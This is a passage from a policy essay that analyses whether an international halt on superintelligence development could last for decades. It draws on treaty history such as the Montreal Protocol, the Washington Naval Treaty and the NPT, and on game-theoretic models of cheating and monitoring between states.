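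Someone who puts the risk of going ahead at 5 percent, and whose γ is 2, should therefore support the halt if AI would only make people richer. The same person should oppose it if AI would also halve death rates, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra income does. By the same test, fading fear could end a halt without any change in the economy, because a voter whose risk estimate fell from 5 percent to below 3 would start to think the halt was no longer worthwhile.

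### Who would press for an end

Companies and investors would lose the most per person from a halt, and small groups with large losses usually lobby harder than the much larger public that benefits. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and business investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But the economy as a whole depends less on the AI boom than you might infer from these growth rates. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. If both reversed, the economy would lose about as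 much, but faster.

That would be a mild slowdown for a country as a whole, but a disaster for chipmakers, data-centre builders and their shareholders. It could also come at a bad time. The OECD warned in December that world growth might slow to 2.6 percent next year, instead of 3.3 percent, if a fall in AI shares coincided with higher energy prices and borrowing costs, according to CFi.CN's *经合组织预测AI热潮将驱动全球经济明年加速* (2026).

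The industry might not be united against a halt. Companies with the best existing models might come to support one, because it would free them from the cost of training new models and no newcomer could overtake them with a stronger system. Chipmakers and start-ups would have much less reason to support it.

Patients would have a stronger moral claim. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, or more than 1.5 billion over a twenty-five-year halt. He assumes that people now have forty years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it would raise life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97 percent. When he allows for safety research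 making a later launch less dangerous, the best delay is usually under ten years.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, so his sum leaves out the loss of all future generations. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Not all older people want to hurry, either. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects Bostrom's conclusion in *full speed ahead* and worries that the AI race will kill him before he reaches 65. But dying patients could have influence without winning the philosophical argument. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists pushed regulators into giving patients faster access to experimental drugs. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep developing narrow medical AI, and how angry patients became might depend on its progress.

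Finance ministries would feel the pressure more slowly. If a government's debt equals its annual GDP, one extra percentage point of annual growth for twenty years would cut that debt to 82 percent of GDP, even before any extra tax revenue. Ageing countries, including China, whose population has been shrinking since 2022, also have fewer workers to pay for each pensioner. Shenk warns that governments may borrow against AI windfalls that never arrive. A government that had done so before a halt would need faster AI progress to balance its budget.

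However, faster AI would not reliably raise government revenue. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, so governments that depend on taxing wages would have to find other revenue. Nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, would be unemployed. These occupations employ 62 percent of American workers. A halt would protect many of those workers' jobs, and they could become its largest group of supporters. Governments might fear revolution more than slow growth. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that revolutions had followed in the past where 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find work.

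### How the Montreal Protocol kept a profitable product off the market

The Montreal Protocol has restrained a profitable industry for almost thirty-eight years. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve production by the end of the 1990s. The agreement came into force in 1989, and its members soon tightened it into a complete phase-out, with a few exemptions for essential uses. Rich countries stopped production in 1996 and poorer ones in 2010.

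The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limiting CFCs would bring Americans benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, worth over a hundred times the cost. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted limits for years but came out in favour of international ones in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell substitutes at higher prices once CFCs were illegal.

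AI has only partial equivalents to the substitutes for CFCs. Narrow systems and existing general models could do some of what more capable AI would have done, and the companies that own them could profit from a halt, as DuPont hoped to profit from the CFC ban. But the only full substitute for a dangerous superintelligence would be a safe one, and the purpose of a halt would be to wait until one could be built. Frontier AI is also the main business of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas DuPont could stop making CFCs and remain a chemical company.

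The Montreal Protocol's trade measures are easier to copy. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later stopped buying refrigerators and air conditioners that contained them. This gave countries that wanted to export those goods a reason to join. An AI agreement could deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines that make them, which is a stronger threat as long as a few firms control the supply. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from outsiders, though services delivered over the internet are much harder to block than refrigerators at a port.

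The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Monitoring stations around the world could detect the emissions because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

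Paying poorer countries was the other important part of the Montreal Protocol. China and India refused to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. A halt could offer poorer countries low-cost access to existing models and the computers to run them, but compensating them fully would cost vastly more. One percentage point of growth in India is worth roughly $40 billion in one year, about ten times what the fund has approved. Poorer countries would also have more reason than rich ones to refuse a halt. Jones points out that people with low incomes gain the most from each extra dollar, so they would accept a larger risk of catastrophe in return for faster growth.

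## How the incentive to cheat changes as computing gets cheaper

Both sides would give up growth under a halt, but a government that secretly kept developing AI could build a lead while its rival complied. Whether it would cheat depends mostly on how soon the rival would find out and what the rival could still do by then.

### When keeping the deal pays

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. A government that advances while its rival pauses gets the highest payoff, T (temptation). If both pause, each gets R (reward), and if both race, each gets P (punishment). A government that pauses while its rival advances gets the lowest payoff, S. Because T > R > P > S, each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both pause. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025)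 shows how the United States and China could get stuck this way, with neither able to slow down alone.

The prospects improve if the governments face the same choice every year, because each can punish cheating by racing from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a government puts on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. Obeying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Obeying is therefore at least as good when

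δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative payoffs that can be used here, though it labels them with different letters: T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. These give a threshold of 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A government that values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's would get a total of 25 by obeying and 12.2 by cheating.

If the rival takes k years to notice, the cheat collects T for all of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Slow detection makes the deal much harder to keep:

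| Years before the rival notices | Lowest discount factor at which obeying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

A short political horizon has a similar effect. A leader with a discount factor of 0.95 would obey the halt even if cheating could stay hidden for 22 years. Suppose the same leader had a one-in-four chance of losing office each year and cared nothing for what came after. The leader's discount factor would fall to 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71, and the leader would gain by cheating if it could stay hidden for four years. But in practice a secret AI programme might take years to produce anything, so a leader who expected to leave soon would bear the risk of exposure while a successor got the benefit.

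The formula also assumes that the injured government can go back to racing on equal terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption. They model two companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. If either company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that ends all profits. If progress stays hidden for a while, a company that cheats builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the threat of a race keeps both companies to the safe pace only if progress is revealed soon enough. When the risk is low, they race no matter how soon progress is revealed.

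### Why the time to react shrinks

Gan mainly argues that the delay an agreement can tolerate gets shorter as the pause goes on. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, but progress rises more slowly than computing, so research capacity doubles every year.

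At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by picking up what the leader already knows. If only the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy as it got closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both countries obey a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing with which to close the same gap. It would need 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

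This catch-up time, less any time needed to restart development, is the leader's window for discovering and answering a breakout. Let w be its length and m the number of discoveries that monitors would make per month on average. A cheat escapes for the whole window with probability e^(−mw) and then gets T. If monitors catch it, the rival restarts and both get P. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

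m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] / w = 0.383/w

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country, and neither would pay more than it gains from the pause, R − P = 1.5. So m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556, or one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pause.

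The date is sensitive to the inputs. If the leader needed a month to restart, it would move to month 14.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Between two equally capable countries, where a breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the date is month 12.4.

Deterrence also gives limited protection here. The minimum level of monitoring deters a cheat only by making the odds unattractive, and it would still have a 68 percent chance of escaping detection. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than either government would pay for in this example.

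Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and no evidence establishes their values. Gan also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first, even if the follower cheated from the start. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

### Running the clock for five, twenty and thirty years

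Gan presents this as a test that the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A must pass, and leaves open whether it would. After five years, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of only 1.1 months. For both countries to keep accepting the cost for the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, with everything else unchanged.

The same equations can be applied to a pause lasting decades. The table assumes that both countries obey the pause, that computing keeps doubling every six months, and that a cheater can use all its country's computing. For equal countries, the time a cheater needs after d months of pause is (12/ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12)).

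| Time into the halt | Computing, compared with the start | Follower catches up in | An equal gains a decisive lead in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 5 years | 1,000 times | 1.1 months | 16 days |
| 10 years | 1 million times | 28 hours | 12 hours |
| 20 years | 1 trillion times | 97 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 30 years | 1 quintillion times | 0.1 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

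The last rows are unrealistic, since nobody could build a trillion times as much computing power in twenty years. But no halt could last for decades if computing power grew at anything like this pace.

A long halt could survive only slow growth in computing. The window would stay above 6.9 months only if a country's computing grew no more than about sixfold over the whole halt, assuming equal rivals, or about fourteenfold if the follower began six months behind. Those limits work out to 10 or 14 percent a year over twenty years, and 6 or 9 percent over thirty, compared with 300 percent in Gan's example. Better algorithms would count toward the same limits. If they improved threefold every year, as the MIRI drafters estimate, they would reach even the fourteenfold limit in under two and a half years without any new chips. A halt that capped training runs but did not restrict chip and algorithm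 research would soon give both governments a reason to cheat.

Monitoring data centres would help, because a cheat could then use only a small part of its country's computing. Limiting the cheat to 1 percent of that computing would delay every date in Gan's example by about forty months. The delay would be longer if computing grew more slowly, reaching about twenty years at growth of 25 percent a year.

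### How safety research and fear change the payoffs

An agreement can also raise R, the value of obeying. Gan considers a pause in which both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window shrinks to 5.4 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Even if research removed all the risk, though, R would be only 2.8, and an agreement with the same monitoring costs would last only about forty months.

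The effect of greater fear depends on what governments fear. In Gan's example, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if one country advances and 40 percent if both race. If they raised the second figure to 50 percent, P would fall to 0.7 and the agreement would last until about month 28. Above 53 percent, however, racing would be worse than staying paused while the rival advanced. A government would then no longer respond to a breakout, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fearing discovery. In Gan's own simulation the risks are much higher, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. There, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research has made a race safe enough to be a credible threat.

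Fear of the secret programme itself could deter cheating without any such threat. If governments thought a lone breakout had more than a 34 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the payoff from cheating while others complied (T) would fall below the payoff from mutual compliance (R), and they would have no incentive to cheat even if nobody was watching.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) measure the same fear as the harm from losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Their game is played once, and racing carries a 15 percent risk. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and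 colleagues think that governments' estimate of the harm is rising, but much of their evidence is expert statements, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, and that kind of concern can fade.

If governments came to see the risk of disaster as low enough, there might be no dilemma left. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always develop safely end with 59 points each, while two who always cut corners each end with 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Below a risk of about 13 percent, both players prefer the race. Two governments that believed the risk was that low would not need to cheat, because they could agree to end the halt.

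### When monitoring reveals too much

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what monitoring reveals. Inspectors must see enough to catch a cheat, but what they see may also help their government attack the inspected country or outdo its forces. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal works only if it is transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough for the inspected state. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating gives away too much, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by disarming.

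They find this trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. Governments could still limit battleships, because spies could count them without inspections. The Cold War superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and agreed to inspections only where inspectors would learn little else.

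AI is a difficult case because the same data centre may hold military and commercial secrets. For this reason, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Gan's shrinking window makes the trade-off worse over time. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout roughly doubles in the first two years of the pause. If that means more intrusive inspections, a government could refuse them on security grounds long before it objected to the cost.

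### Hardware that lets each side answer at once

Special hardware on AI chips might ease both problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor on each chip that could prove how the chip had been used. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of any model above a set size. This proof could show that a data centre was complying without giving inspectors access to everything inside it.

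Their case for stability rests on speed. If a breach comes to light almost immediately, the other side can restart at once and the cheat gains little. Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1 and call the value of winning a race U. If p is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the cheat's chance of winning it, obeying is better when

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

If U is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, a government should obey unless cheating gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Immediate detection would keep that chance near 50 percent. But if U is 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, so a government that expected great power from victory would be much harder to deter. Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as no better than catastrophe. If a government valued defeat at 0.3 instead of zero, the 74 percent threshold would drop to 68 percent.

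They conclude that chips that only report their use would probably make an agreement more stable than chips that enforce its rules. A government whose chips only report can abandon the limits as soon as its rival does, but if the chips enforce the rules, a government that secretly found a flaw could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. The drawback of chips that only report is that one breach could end the halt overnight, with both countries turning all their computing to the banned work.

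Fast detection is also useful only if governments act on it. The United States first raised Russia's banned missile in private more than five years before it gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty. A chip could report a breach within hours, but the other government would still have to believe the report, rule out a malfunction, and decide to restart a dangerous race. If computing had kept growing during the halt, that government might have only weeks to do this.

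## Countries outside the agreement and newly rising powers

The United States and China would lead a halt because they lead in AI today. Over twenty or thirty years, other countries could learn to build the forbidden systems, and a treaty designed around the present leaders might leave out a government whose participation it needs.

### How far rankings move in thirty years

A diplomat deciding in the early 1990s which economies an agreement needed might well have left out China. *The World in PPP* (2026), from EAC-PM, a council that advises India's prime minister, puts China at 4 percent of world output in 1992, adjusted for price differences between countries. The United States had a fifth, Japan 8.2 percent, Germany 6 percent and Russia 4.9 percent. On a similar measure, the World Bank's *ICP 2021* puts China first in 2021 at 18.9 percent, followed by the United States at 15.5 percent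 and India at 7.2 percent. Japan's share fell fastest at market exchange rates, from 17.6 percent in 1994 to 6 percent in 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2016).

A country's position in technology can change even faster. Japanese firms sold about half of the world's semiconductors in 1988 and about a tenth three decades later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that China had about 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing in 2019, 40 percent at the start of 2022 and 15 percent in March 2025, though the peak may reflect patchy data.

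### Who could build frontier AI

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on national AI capacity, uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the notable models that each country's laboratories release.

| Measure | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing installed since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
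| Main chip designer's output in 2026, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips |
| Notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each |

The two governments may not agree on how much computing each has at the start. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese research academy's estimate that China has 39 percent of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States has 31 percent. Epoch's method is easier to check, but negotiators in Beijing might use the Chinese figure.

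Company plans would widen the American lead. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that 73 percent of the AI data-centre capacity expected by 2030 would be in the United States, 5 percent in China and 3 percent in Britain. These figures are based on publicly disclosed plans, so they probably understate China's share.

Dozens of governments could afford the chips for a training run far above the MIRI draft's cap. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, would take 100,000 H100 chips about eight months at half their rated speed, and the chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The obstacle is buying them, because so few firms make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines.

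Better algorithms would weaken that obstacle. If they kept cutting the computing needed by two-thirds each year, about 400 chips could do the same job after five years. Outsiders working alone would progress more slowly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage, but a halt lasting decades would give it that time.

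South Korea is probably closest to joining the leaders, because it already has capable laboratories and two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need. India has a large economy and many engineers, and the Gulf monarchies have money and energy. Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in supercomputing. Epoch AI found that they played only marginal roles in AI computing in 2025, but they still have the scientists to become leaders again.

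### Japan rejects its place in the Washington treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ranked countries by the tonnage of battleships it allowed them, with 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American total because they thought a smaller fleet could not defeat an American one crossing the Pacific. American codebreakers knew from Tokyo's telegrams that Japan would settle for 60 percent. In return for Japan accepting that limit, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

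Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led Japan's delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. Another admiral on the delegation, Katō Kanji, thought a great power should not accept second rank. His side gained strength after 1930, when Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overrode the naval staff to accept limits on cruisers and smaller ships. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the next year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations.

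At talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded the same limit for all the leading navies. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that they had more ocean to defend. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built.

Japan had not outgrown its allotted 60 percent, which was generous for an economy roughly a fifth the size of the American one. Katō Tomosaburō was proved right about the building race in 1940, when Congress approved an expansion of the US Navy by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. A rising country may therefore reject a limit that serves it well if its leaders find the ranking humiliating or plan conquests that the limit would hinder.

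The MIRI draft sets the same training cap for every member instead of using ratios, but it gives members unequal power over the agreement. Only the United States and China would start with seats on the Executive Council, and they could amend the text without other members' consent.

### The countries that stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT also fixed its list of nuclear powers at the start, recognising only states that had exploded a device before 1967. That included China, which first tested in October 1964, but excluded India. India refused to sign, and in 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Pakistan had begun its own programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and both countries tested weapons in May 1998. Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, had probably built its first by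 the late 1960s.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and inspectors later found evidence that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. It froze its reactors in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, but that deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of its old notice remained. Other members disputed this reasoning, and successive review conferences avoided ruling on whether it was still a party. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

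Nuclear weapons have still spread to fewer countries than John F. Kennedy feared. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, he told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six by 1970, counting Israel, and there are nine now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy was warning what might happen if diplomacy failed, American alliances protected several of the likeliest candidates, and other countries decided that a bomb was not worth having.

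A halt would need a much better enforcement record than that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Scher and colleagues compare one superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Only three countries outside the NPT have carried out a first nuclear test in the nearly 57 years since it came into force, or about one every nineteen years. If outsiders built superintelligence as often, a halt would have only about a 26 percent chance of getting through twenty-five years without one. The rate could be lower for superintelligence, which might be much harder to build than a bomb and which the coalition would try harder to stop.

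### How the MIRI draft would treat outsiders

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries that stayed out could not own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and members would deny them chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would also agree not to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere. The draft treats any AI development beyond its limits and without the coalition's permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country that never joined could become a target by training a model that was ordinary in 2025.

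Members could respond with "protective actions". Except in emergencies, they would first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before turning to sabotage, chip seizures or military strikes. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that left the agreement would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and would still face protective actions if it raced for superintelligence.

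The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that countries outside the agreement would matter even if they never came close to building superintelligence. A member could hide banned work in their territory, researchers could move there, and unrestricted firms could undercut firms in member countries, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay to monitor the outsiders. The team mainly proposes bringing these countries into the agreement.

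### Persuading or forcing countries to join

Sharing benefits is the least hostile way to bring outside countries into the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing and helping poorer ones pay for monitoring. This would give a country without its own chips more than it could get alone. But technical help can spread the skills that a halt tries to contain, as Canada's supply of a reactor to India did. Generous offers to holdouts can also annoy countries that joined early. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters allowed civil nuclear trade with India although it had never signed the NPT. Members that had given up nuclear weapons to get such trade could then question what they had gained.

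Security guarantees address a different motive, fear of a neighbour. South Korea and Taiwan both dropped secret nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, whose protection they needed. Founders of a halt could likewise promise to defend members against cyberattacks or coercion by a country that built stronger AI. Such promises would be hard to believe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine had agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Guarantees could also strain relations between the halt's two central members, the United States and China, since Beijing might see an American promise to India or Japan as an alliance against China.

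Chip controls have the best chance of physically stopping an outsider, at least at first. Even China, which has spent heavily on its own chip industry, is far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines before then. Chips also break down and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would become less useful over time.

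But smugglers get chips past export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. A country outside the agreement would need less than a sixth of the smuggled amount for the 10²⁷ FLOP run described above.

BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from evading restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing is equal to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences to export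 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had refused to enforce after protests from industry and allies. A halt would need a system at least as broad to stay in place for decades, and American policy has been much less steady than that. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful chip Washington had approved for export there. Less than a year later, Washington was tightening its rules again.

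Controls also give their targets a reason to stop relying on foreign suppliers. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that China's chipmaker SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. China also cut off supplies of rare earths to the United States. SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary said Washington had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart the shipments. If China joined a halt, it could help to enforce controls on others. But once it could make advanced chips without foreign help, the controls would work only as long as Beijing wanted them to. This would probably be the case for most of a halt that began in 2027.

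Sanctions are easier to justify than force and can be lifted as a reward. They hurt North Korea badly without stopping it from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Once a government has lost most of its trade, further sanctions threaten it less, and it may decide that only the forbidden technology can protect it. Sanctions also depend on the great powers staying on good terms. In 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

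Force can destroy a data centre quickly. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But an attack might also lead the target country to hide its work. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret uranium programme. Since the 2025 strikes, Iranian politicians have called more loudly for leaving the NPT. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons, such as India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, would be far more dangerous. If India refused to join a halt, the coalition would have to rely almost entirely on persuasion and chip controls.

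### Would a halt freeze the present ranking?

Countries that expect to become more powerful can object that a halt would preserve the current balance of power. Commentators at King's College London note that in 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. India made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, argued that the NPT let a few states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else.

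Advocates of a halt can reply that a country gains nothing by winning the race if it dies with everyone else. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a government that understood this would want to join a ban and help enforce it. It also concedes that a country might gamble if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. So this reply persuades only governments that already accept most of the book's argument about the danger.

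China could have a reason to accept a halt even if its leaders do not fear extinction from AI, because without one its gap with the United States might widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. A halt would stop the United States from using that advantage to build more capable systems, and might benefit China more than the United States. But Chinese leaders would have to believe the forecast, and they may trust their own industry more than foreign analysts do.

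South Korea or India would have a stronger complaint. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep using models they had trained above the cap, but a country without such a model could never train one. Sharing the existing models would partly address this, if the countries that owned them could not cut off access in a dispute. The founders could also let everyone train up to the level of the best existing models, but that would mean raising the cap and accepting more danger.

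Another answer is to give rising countries a share of the decisions. Scher and colleagues would allow the Executive Council to expand, but they don't say when a country would qualify. Offering a seat to any member country above a certain share of the world's computing power would make joining the council depend less on the founders' goodwill. It would also weaken enforcement, because every council member must approve a surprise inspection, so each new one could block inspections of its own sites. Barring council members from voting on their own cases would solve that, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept the same rule.

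## Changes of government in democracies and autocracies

The leaders who signed a halt would not be in power twenty-five years later. American voters choose a president every four years, while China's ruling party has no fixed date for replacing its leader. Political scientists have long argued about whether democracies or autocracies keep their promises longer, and most of their evidence comes from military alliances.

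### Which kind of government should be more reliable?

Alexis de Tocqueville doubted in the 1830s that democracies could manage foreign policy well, because their leaders and public opinion changed so often. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that organised interest groups have an advantage over ordinary voters, and that each change of government gives these groups another chance to get the policies they want. Under a halt, chipmakers could wait for a president more sympathetic to their interests.

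Democracies can also hold leaders to a promise. Journalists and opposition politicians can expose a breach, and a leader who breaks a popular agreement may lose votes. Legislatures and courts can block an exit. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) notes that Congress stopped Donald Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia, and that a South African court stopped the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. She adds that an American president needs the support of about half the voters, so two successive presidents will share some supporters. A ruler in an oligarchy may need the support of only 5 percent of the population, and the next ruler may depend on a different 5 percent.

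An autocrat can more easily keep a promise after the public tires of its burdens, and may stay in office for decades. But nobody at home can make him keep that promise, and he can break it in secret, as Soviet leaders did with the ban on germ weapons. When he dies or loses power, outsiders may not know who will replace him or what the new leader will want.

### What studies of alliances found

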